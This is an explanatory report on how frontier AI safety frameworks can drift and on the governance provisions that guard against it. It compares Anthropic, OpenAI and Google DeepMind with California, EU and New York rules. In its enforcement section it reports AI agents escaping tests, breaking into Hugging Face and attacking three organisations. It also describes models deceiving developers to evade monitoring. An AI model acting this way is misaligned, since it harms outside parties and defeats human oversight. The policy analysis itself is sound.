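# Governance provisions against drift in frontier AI developers' safety frameworks

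## What is a frontier safety framework, and how can a company drift from it?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of the most capable ("frontier") AI models says which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. These abilities could contribute to mass harm, such as by helping a novice make a biological weapon. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or further review. Safeguards lower the risk, for example by filtering out dangerous requests or tightening security around the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

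Companies write these documents themselves and can rewrite them. Laws in California and the European Union now require some of the contents, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still describes its framework as voluntary in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A company can also drift from its own rules, meaning that it departs from them gradually until the departure seems normal.

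### From a threshold to a release

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, follows the usual sequence in its rule on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, staff run what the company calls early warning evaluations. They test the model on specific threat scenarios and aim to give it the extra tools and computing time that a determined user might add. They also set an alert level below the threshold, so that they get a warning before a later version can cross the threshold between two rounds of testing.

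If the model reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind applies two sets of safeguards. It recommends a security standard for the weights that starts from a scale by the research institute RAND and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. To limit how the model is used, it may train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor accounts, verify users, and pay people who find ways around the defences. Staff then test those defences, estimate the remaining risk and write a safety case, a structured argument that this risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind can release the model outside the company only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the safety case.

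Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows much the same order. For CBRN weapons, it presents threat models, then capability assessments, then a conclusion. A later chapter covers how well the safeguards withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get around them. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the release on 13 October 2026, with access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers.

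Google DeepMind has some discretion at each step of this process. It may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. It may accept weaker security than it recommends if it judges the existing level adequate, for example because that level matches what others apply to similar models. It may move the alert level if the model still looks far from the threshold. There can be good reasons for any of these decisions, but they can also loosen safeguards without anyone breaking a rule.

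### Where the frameworks came from

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, traces the idea to its own work in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. In it, OpenAI (2023) graded models from "low" to "critical" in four areas of risk. The company would deploy only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and would keep developing only those that scored "high" or below. It also set up a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company to advise its leadership and board. Google DeepMind published its first version on 17 May 2024.

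Four days later, the South Korean and British governments hosted a summit in Seoul where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that point. They agreed to assign internal roles and resources for keeping these promises, and to explain what part outsiders play in assessing risk. The commitments had no enforcement mechanism. By the time Anthropic adopted version 2.2 of its policy in May 2025, METR counted twelve developers with a published framework.

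The newest identifiable versions from the three companies that started the practice are these:

| Developer | Framework | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | 15 April 2025 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | First version | 28 May 2026 |

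It is clearer for some frameworks than for others that the version listed is still in force in December 2026. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* on 12 November that the latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was a risk report from August, which leaves version 3.4 as the current text. Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon assesses the model against "tracked" capability levels, which Google DeepMind introduced in version 3.1. The least certain is OpenAI's main framework, the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which applies its practices to Californian and European legal requirements, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach but gave no version number. METR's list gives version 2.

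Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit. xAI published a draft that month and a finished version in August. Developers revise these documents often, so the original texts may no longer apply.

### Two ways to drift

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how such slippage happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. The joint's design allowed for no damage to the rings, but engineers had found eroded rings after earlier flights. They studied the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, and they judged the next case against the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of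 deviance. People in an organisation depart from a standard, nothing terrible follows, and after enough repetitions the departure looks normal to them. In her account, nobody had to break a rule knowingly. Engineers and managers approved each new level of damage in the required reviews.

An AI developer can weaken its framework by not complying with it as written, or by amending it to fit what the company already does or would like to do.

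One small episode at Anthropic involved both. In its online log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) still includes an October 2024 review of how well it had followed the first version. It had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area of risk, the tests did not explicitly establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that these issues posed minimal risk, then published a new version of the policy that extended the deadline to six months.

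Anthropic explained that the short interval had led to rushed, poorer tests. That may well be right, and a three-day delay is close to harmless in any case. Still, the company missed a deadline, saw no harm come of it and gave itself a longer one, which is the pattern Vaughan found at NASA. The difference is that Anthropic published the breach and the amendment together, so outsiders could judge whether the amendment excused the breach. The company concluded from its review that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its own compliance. Both changes make noncompliance less likely, but more flexible rules do so partly by requiring less of the company.

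It may be better for a company to amend its framework than to break it. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped its promise to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow in practice, though GovAI also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The argument has considerable merit, because an amendment leaves two texts that anyone can compare, while noncompliance may leave no public trace. But it depends on amendments having some downside for the company, since a company that can change any rule that becomes inconvenient never has to break one.

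Readers may also have expected more permanence than the text offered. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the rewrite by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The commentary concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself irrevocably.

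Loose wording makes noncompliance harder to identify. OpenAI's 2023 rule against deploying a model that scored above "medium" was specific enough for a violation to be clear. Anthropic's current policy also contains specific duties, but it separates the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Falling short of those recommendations would not breach the policy.

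### Five provisions against drift

Five kinds of provision can make drift harder. Anthropic's policy has a version of each, so it serves for illustration.

Naming a responsible officer mainly guards against noncompliance, because one identifiable person has to answer for whether the company follows its framework. At Anthropic this is the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who oversees the policy's implementation and approves relevant decisions about training and release. The RSO also proposes amendments to the policy and decides how to interpret it, and so could help loosen the policy as easily as keep it from being loosened. Google DeepMind's one-paragraph section on governance does not name such an officer.

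A channel for reporting noncompliance relies on staff, who are likely to see a company depart from its rules long before outsiders do. Anthropic lets staff report anonymously and gives them a choice of recipients.

An amendment procedure puts a proposed change before people other than those who want it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees own no Anthropic stock and elect a majority of the board. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed.

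A duty to justify loosened safeguards applies to both routes, since a company can loosen a safeguard with or without changing the framework's text. Anthropic's main instrument is the Risk Report, an assessment of catastrophic risk that it publishes every three to six months. Each report must cover noteworthy changes in safeguards since the previous one. This baseline is a weakness if Vaughan is right, because a long series of small changes can pass when each is compared only with the last. Anthropic partly compensates by also requiring an estimate of the absolute risk that remains.

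External reviewers, who have not grown used to the company's habits, can expose noncompliance and test whether the reasons for a looser rule are sound. Anthropic promises that a third party will check about once a year whether it followed its own procedures, and that outsiders will review its Risk Reports in certain cases.

### Promises, use and what outsiders can see

A provision in a published framework is only a promise until someone applies it. For example, one clause in Anthropic's policy applies only when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose the same danger. The board and the LTBT must then both approve the Risk Report.

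Other provisions have left public evidence of use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows that external review took place and had some independence, since METR disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

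Outsiders cannot observe how some other provisions are used. Anthropic commits to investigating staff reports of noncompliance and updating its board on them every quarter, but it says only that it "may" tell the public about a serious and substantiated case. The absence of a public notice therefore doesn't show how much noncompliance, if any, staff have reported. Google DeepMind's yearly review is visible in part, since *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions in just under two years, showing that the company revises the text. The review must also assess whether the company has followed the framework, but that assessment goes to internal governance bodies, with no promise to publish it. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and external accountability limited.

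Sometimes a company discloses a decision without disclosing the grounds for it. In a securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated research, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. According to Zinner, the company based this on its expectations of future models and did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement, and some of the company's forecasts remain confidential. Anthropic's policy requires external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses this threshold. The filing does not identify the future models, so outsiders cannot tell from it when that requirement will begin to apply.

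## What does the law require of these frameworks?

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025) predicted that the law would set a precedent for other AI laws, and New York has since adopted much of SB 53's text. The European Union relies on a voluntary code that sets out how developers can comply with its AI Act.

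### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties relevant to drift apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

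SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards that follow from them, its use of outside assessors, its response to safety incidents and the risks of using its own models internally. On internal governance, the framework has to describe only how the developer approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation" of the rest. The law does not require a named officer, a safety committee or a board vote, so a developer can probably meet this requirement without making clear who is responsible for the framework.

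Under SB 53, the company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification, and no regulator has to approve the change. A company could therefore remove a safeguard from its framework and still comply by publishing the new text and its honest reasons by that deadline. Anthropic has set itself a stricter deadline by promising to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

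SB 53 also requires a justification only for changes to the framework itself, so a company that loosens a safeguard its framework never specified does not have to justify doing so. Some of the effect may still show in the report the company must publish with each new or substantially modified model. That report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part.

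The law is stronger against noncompliance. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to comply with its own framework, even though it chose the rules, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. These provisions give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less. Had SB 53 applied in 2024, Anthropic's three-day delay in testing could have counted as a violation, but there would have been almost no such risk if it had only promised to test "regularly".

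Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company in the "large" category.

SB 53's most detailed provisions protect staff who report problems. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employer may not retaliate against these employees or use a contract to silence them if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate.

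Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, except any whom the report accuses. Because breaking the framework is itself a violation, staff can use this channel to report noncompliance as well as danger to the public. An engineer outside the risk teams has no guaranteed access, although California's general whistleblower law still applies.

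The rules on incidents are narrower. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in one incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count before anyone is hurt, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

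Large developers also send the Office summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, by default every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries or the incident reports through California's public records law.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with CBRN weapons and loss of control over a model. The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a provider can do this. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

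The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs nevertheless assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, they urged the Commission to narrow the scope before the threshold covered hundreds of models.

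Signatories must attach a changelog to every framework update, giving a version number and date and explaining how and why the text changed. California requires a justification only for material changes. Signatories must also give the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, unredacted access to the framework and each update within five business days of confirming it. A company confirms an update by obtaining the approvals its own procedures require. It decides whose approval it needs, but it must describe those procedures in the framework.

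The code also requires the framework to be at least "state-of-the-art", a minimum that SB 53 lacks. This limits how far a company can loosen its framework by amendment. But the minimum might fall if the leading developers all loosened their frameworks together, because the code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice, and best practice as what providers of these models accept.

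At least every 12 months after releasing a model, a signatory must assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed the framework. It must record any failures to do so since the last assessment, with the reasons, and plan how to fix anything that risks causing more. The assessment must happen sooner if the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework or its adherence to it, such as a serious incident or a safeguard becoming much less effective. This comes close to a duty to look for drift. But the rule that gives the AI Office access within five days covers only the framework and its updates, and the code's publication rule does not mention the assessment.

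A company that loosens a model's safeguards may also have to update its Model Report, in which it describes the safeguards to the AI Office and justifies why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that materially undermines that justification, it must repeat the full assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Removing an important filter would presumably count as such a change.

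Companies can skip parts of this process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. To keep small increases in risk from adding up, the code requires that the earlier model either went through the full assessment itself or was on the market before the code came out.

The code is also more specific than SB 53 about responsibility inside the company. Signatories must assign people to oversee the handling of systemic risk, manage the risk, monitor how others manage it, and assure the board or a similar body that the process works. The AI Office will presume that a company has done this properly if, among other things, it assigns the monitoring to a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development. Companies can make other arrangements, so the code encourages this appointment but does not strictly require it.

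Independent external evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, must test the model. The external evaluators cannot depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. A company can skip external evaluation if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. These evaluators test what the model can do, not whether the company followed its framework. The code calls for external assurance that the company followed its framework only "as appropriate".

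The code has weaker provisions for staff who report problems. It lists active reporting channels, yearly notice of the whistleblower policy and non-retaliation as examples of a healthy risk culture, so none of them is a separate duty. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive also applies, but the code's chairs thought existing protections were too limited. They recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated channel that allows anonymous communication.

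The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon as signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation (Kroet 2025, Euronews), but it still has to comply with the AI Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that do not follow the code must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

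### New York's law and the federal proposals

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. It also repeats California's rules on annual review, justification within 30 days and false statements. It differs slightly in requiring a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each matter, which may make a vague framework harder to defend.

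Under New York's RAISE Act, developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the original maximums at $10 million and $30 million. The final law also lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that earlier drafts contained, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

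New York adds a specialised regulator, a new office in its Department of Financial Services. A large developer will need a current disclosure statement on file there to develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and it must pay a share of the office's costs. The statement must name a point of contact and two substitutes. The contact receives official inquiries, so naming one does not make anyone responsible for the framework.

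Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and no federal measure had displaced the state laws by early December 2026. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order does not repeal any state laws, so they remain in force unless a challenge succeeds.

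Two draft bills in Congress would override state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft, which Stan (2026) reported on in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, so it would be stricter in some respects than the laws it replaced. After the November midterm elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, still expected the patchwork of state laws to persist and described a federal standard only as a possibility.

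### The five provisions in the three texts

In this table, "required" means that companies covered by the law or, for the EU, companies that signed the chapter must have the provision. "Encouraged" means that the text recommends the provision or requires companies only to disclose their approach to it.

| Provision | SB 53 (California) | EU Code of Practice | RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
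| Named responsible officer | Absent | Encouraged: a senior executive independent of research and product work | Absent: only a point of contact |
| Channel for reporting noncompliance | Required: anonymous, for staff who handle risk | Encouraged | Absent |
| Amendment procedure | Required: yearly review and publication, with no set approver | Required: yearly assessment, changelog and notice to the AI Office, with no set approver | Required: as in California |
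| Duty to justify loosened safeguards | Required for material changes to the framework | Required for any change to the framework and for some changes to models | Required for material changes to the framework |
| External review | Encouraged: companies disclose their approach and outsiders' involvement | Required for model evaluations, with exceptions | Encouraged: as in California |

A company subject to both SB 53 and the code therefore has some duty on every provision except the named officer. None of the three texts gives anyone outside the company a vote on amendments.

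### Enforcement so far

Outsiders can see little of how SB 53 is working. Critics have alleged that OpenAI breached it, but only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. California's first annual summaries of incident reports and reports from staff are not due until 2027, and they will contain only anonymised totals and similar information.

The European Commission gained stronger powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. For a company with $500 million in sales, the maximum fine would be $15 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

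The first major use of these powers may concern AI agents that escaped from tests. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

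Whether these incidents must be reported depends on each law's definitions. SB 53 would probably not require a developer to report them unless they caused death, injury or catastrophic damage, or a model had deceived its developer in the way the law describes. Under the EU code, a company has five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, whether or not anyone is hurt. A serious incident can also require the company to reassess its framework early.

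It is disputed whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that in October lawyers were already disputing the Act's scope. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code offers some support for that view, because its signatories accept that they should assess risk throughout a model's life, including during development. But the code is only a means of complying with the Act and cannot extend it, so a broad reading of the exemption would leave the EU with little power over how companies test their models before release.

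## Who inside the company is responsible for keeping to the framework?

Neither the state laws nor the EU code strictly requires a company to put one named person in charge of its framework, but Anthropic has done so. OpenAI relies on a committee that advises its chief executive, and Google DeepMind relies on internal review bodies.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic committed to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in the first version of its policy, as GovAI notes, and the post has survived every rewrite. In version 3.4, Anthropic describes the RSO as "a designated member of staff" responsible for implementing the policy, with at least six duties:

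1. Propose updates to the policy as needed.
2. Approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments.
3. Review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.
4. Oversee the policy's implementation, including whether the work gets enough resources.
5. Receive and address reports of possible noncompliance.
6. Make judgment calls on how to interpret and apply the policy.

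The RSO shares the most important approvals with the chief executive. Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report, and colleagues check it for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the RSO then review the report and the feedback, and decide together whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether any development or deployment plans that depend on it can go ahead. They must then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the LTBT. They need approval from those two bodies only if they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose the same danger.

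Since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide jointly, the RSO seems to have a veto. But Anthropic's policy has no rule for a disagreement between them, and it leaves open who appoints the RSO and who can remove them. The veto is weaker if the chief executive can replace an RSO who refuses to approve a launch.

Two of Anthropic's co-founders have held the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Sam McCandlish held it for roughly the policy's first year. In October 2024 he handed it to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and stayed on as chief technology officer. Anthropic also began hiring a Head of Responsible Scaling at that time, so the RSO was meant to have help. The policy doesn't name the current RSO, but Anthropic does not appear to have announced a successor to Kaplan, so he probably still holds the post. That would give him just over two years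 in it by December 2026.

### How OpenAI decides on a release

Suppose OpenAI has a new model that might help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls this "High" capability, and OpenAI may not deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

At OpenAI, staff first run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes as a team of internal safety leaders. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies by outsiders.

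If the model has crossed the threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguards address each route, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release. OpenAI tells the group to keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk.

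The final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", which the company defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership can reject the SAG's recommendation and accept the remaining risk. It can also decide without the SAG's participation, since OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and demand reports, but only the board can overrule leadership, by reversing a decision or ordering a different course.

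The SAG also depends on the people it advises. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them and chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. A member who often recommended delay could lose the seat at the end of the year. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. There should therefore be an internal record if leadership overrules the group, but OpenAI doesn't promise to tell the public.

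The SSC is better placed to resist the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was one of its original members in May 2024, but by September he had left and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair. Still, the framework does not require the committee to vote before a launch. The committee gets "visibility into processes" and has to decide for itself when to look more closely.

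Section 6 of OpenAI's newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, assigns responsibility to two legal entities rather than to an individual. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the EU code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. For more detail, the section refers readers to the decision process in the Preparedness Framework. The document is only a public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains for the EU, so the full version may name the kind of independent senior executive that the code encourages.

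### Turnover among OpenAI's heads of preparedness

OpenAI also has a Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from its models. Nobody has led the team for long, and the head has too little formal power to be the counterpart of Anthropic's RSO. The Preparedness Framework does not mention the post, and the Frontier Governance Framework lists the head of preparedness only as one of several officials who may propose updates.

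| Head of preparedness | Period | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | Late 2023 to July 2024 | 9 months |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to March 2025 | 8 months |
| No known head | March 2025 to February 2026 | 10 months |
| Dylan Scandinaro | February to July or August 2026 | 6 months |

OpenAI moved Mądry to research on AI reasoning without a public announcement. Candela's departure became public three weeks after it happened, when he wrote on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a team building healthcare applications. A spokesperson then said that OpenAI had consolidated all safety governance under the SAG, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and had spread preparedness work across several teams. OpenAI expects the role of chair to rotate, so Agarwal may no longer hold it, and neither framework names the group's members.

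In December 2025, OpenAI was advertising its vacant head of preparedness post with a salary of about $550,000 (Fortune's *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness'*, 2025). OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic and whom Altman called "by far the best candidate" (The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*).

Six months later Scandinaro was no longer head of Preparedness, and the circumstances are still partly in dispute. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Engadget corrected its own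 story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), which described Scandinaro's removal as head as the only change. He reportedly moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

Nobody disputes that different people now lead the different areas of risk at OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The disagreement is mostly over whether what remains is still a team. For accountability, it matters more that Jain, the executive they all report to, has a wider job than the head of preparedness had. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have named a new head of preparedness.

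The more senior safety post has been no more stable. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety, left in July 2026 while OpenAI was merging safety with research under a new vice president. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, also described his successor as an executive in charge of both safety and research. It is unclear how that role relates to Jain's. But if the same executive runs research and makes the final safety decisions below the chief executive, OpenAI has moved away from the separation that the EU code encourages.

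David Robinson, who had previously led transparency work on the safety team, also resigned in the autumn. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026)).

These changes probably did not breach the Preparedness Framework, which gives its duties to the SAG and to leadership, but they could make drift harder to notice. A new head starts from the level of risk the company accepts when they arrive, and may not know how much lower it was two years earlier. Rotation also has benefits. OpenAI defends the SAG's short terms as a source of "fresh and timely perspectives", and someone new may question a habit that everyone else has stopped noticing, although this works best if somebody else stays long enough to remember the old standard.

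### Google DeepMind's review bodies

Google DeepMind has no comparable post. An "appropriate governance function" accepts its safety cases. That wording is hardly more specific than the February 2025 version, in which Google DeepMind (2025) gave the decision to "the appropriate corporate governance body".

Google is more specific in its *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026), which says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while other reviews cover the applications Google builds on those models. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of its senior managers and members of the board of its parent company, Alphabet. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.) Google presents the council as complementing the launch reviews, which suggests that the council deals with broader questions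 than whether to release a particular model.

The Launch Review forum seems most likely to be the "appropriate governance function", although that is a guess from the two descriptions. Even if the guess is correct, the public knows which meeting approves a release but not who would have to answer for a bad decision. A group can draw on more expertise than a single officer and doesn't depend on one person's courage. But each member can assume that someone else has checked the difficult part, and group reviews did not prevent drift at NASA.

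Google has also moved many of the people who supply these bodies with evidence. About 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, were to leave Google DeepMind in September 2026 for the part of Google that handles public policy and government relations, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. The move could make the assessors more independent, because they no longer work for the laboratory whose models they judge. It could also put them further from decisions about training, in a unit that usually works to present the company favourably to officials. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the assessors can still delay a launch, and outsiders can learn little about that from Google's framework.

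### Should one officer have all these duties?

Anthropic's arrangement has the opposite problem. It is clear who is responsible, but the RSO has so many duties that some of them conflict.

Imagine a team wants to release a model before finishing an analysis that the policy arguably requires. The RSO reads the rule narrowly enough that the analysis can wait, and approves the release with the chief executive. An employee who disagrees reports a breach, and the RSO is among the people who can receive the report. If the narrow reading still seems awkward months later, the RSO can propose amending the policy to match it. The RSO may act in good faith throughout, but would be judging their own earlier decision both when handling the report and when proposing the amendment.

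Anthropic has put checks on several of the Responsible Scaling Officer's (RSO's) powers. The board must approve amendments to the framework. Staff can take a complaint to someone other than the RSO, and a complaint about the RSO's conduct must reach a board member. Approvals result in a published Risk Report.

The RSO's power to interpret the policy is the least checked. Anthropic does not promise to record the RSO's interpretations, publish them or let anyone appeal them. The yearly outside review might catch a strained interpretation, but it covers only the main procedural commitments. Much depends on these interpretations, including whether a change in safeguards is "noteworthy" or a new model is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones.

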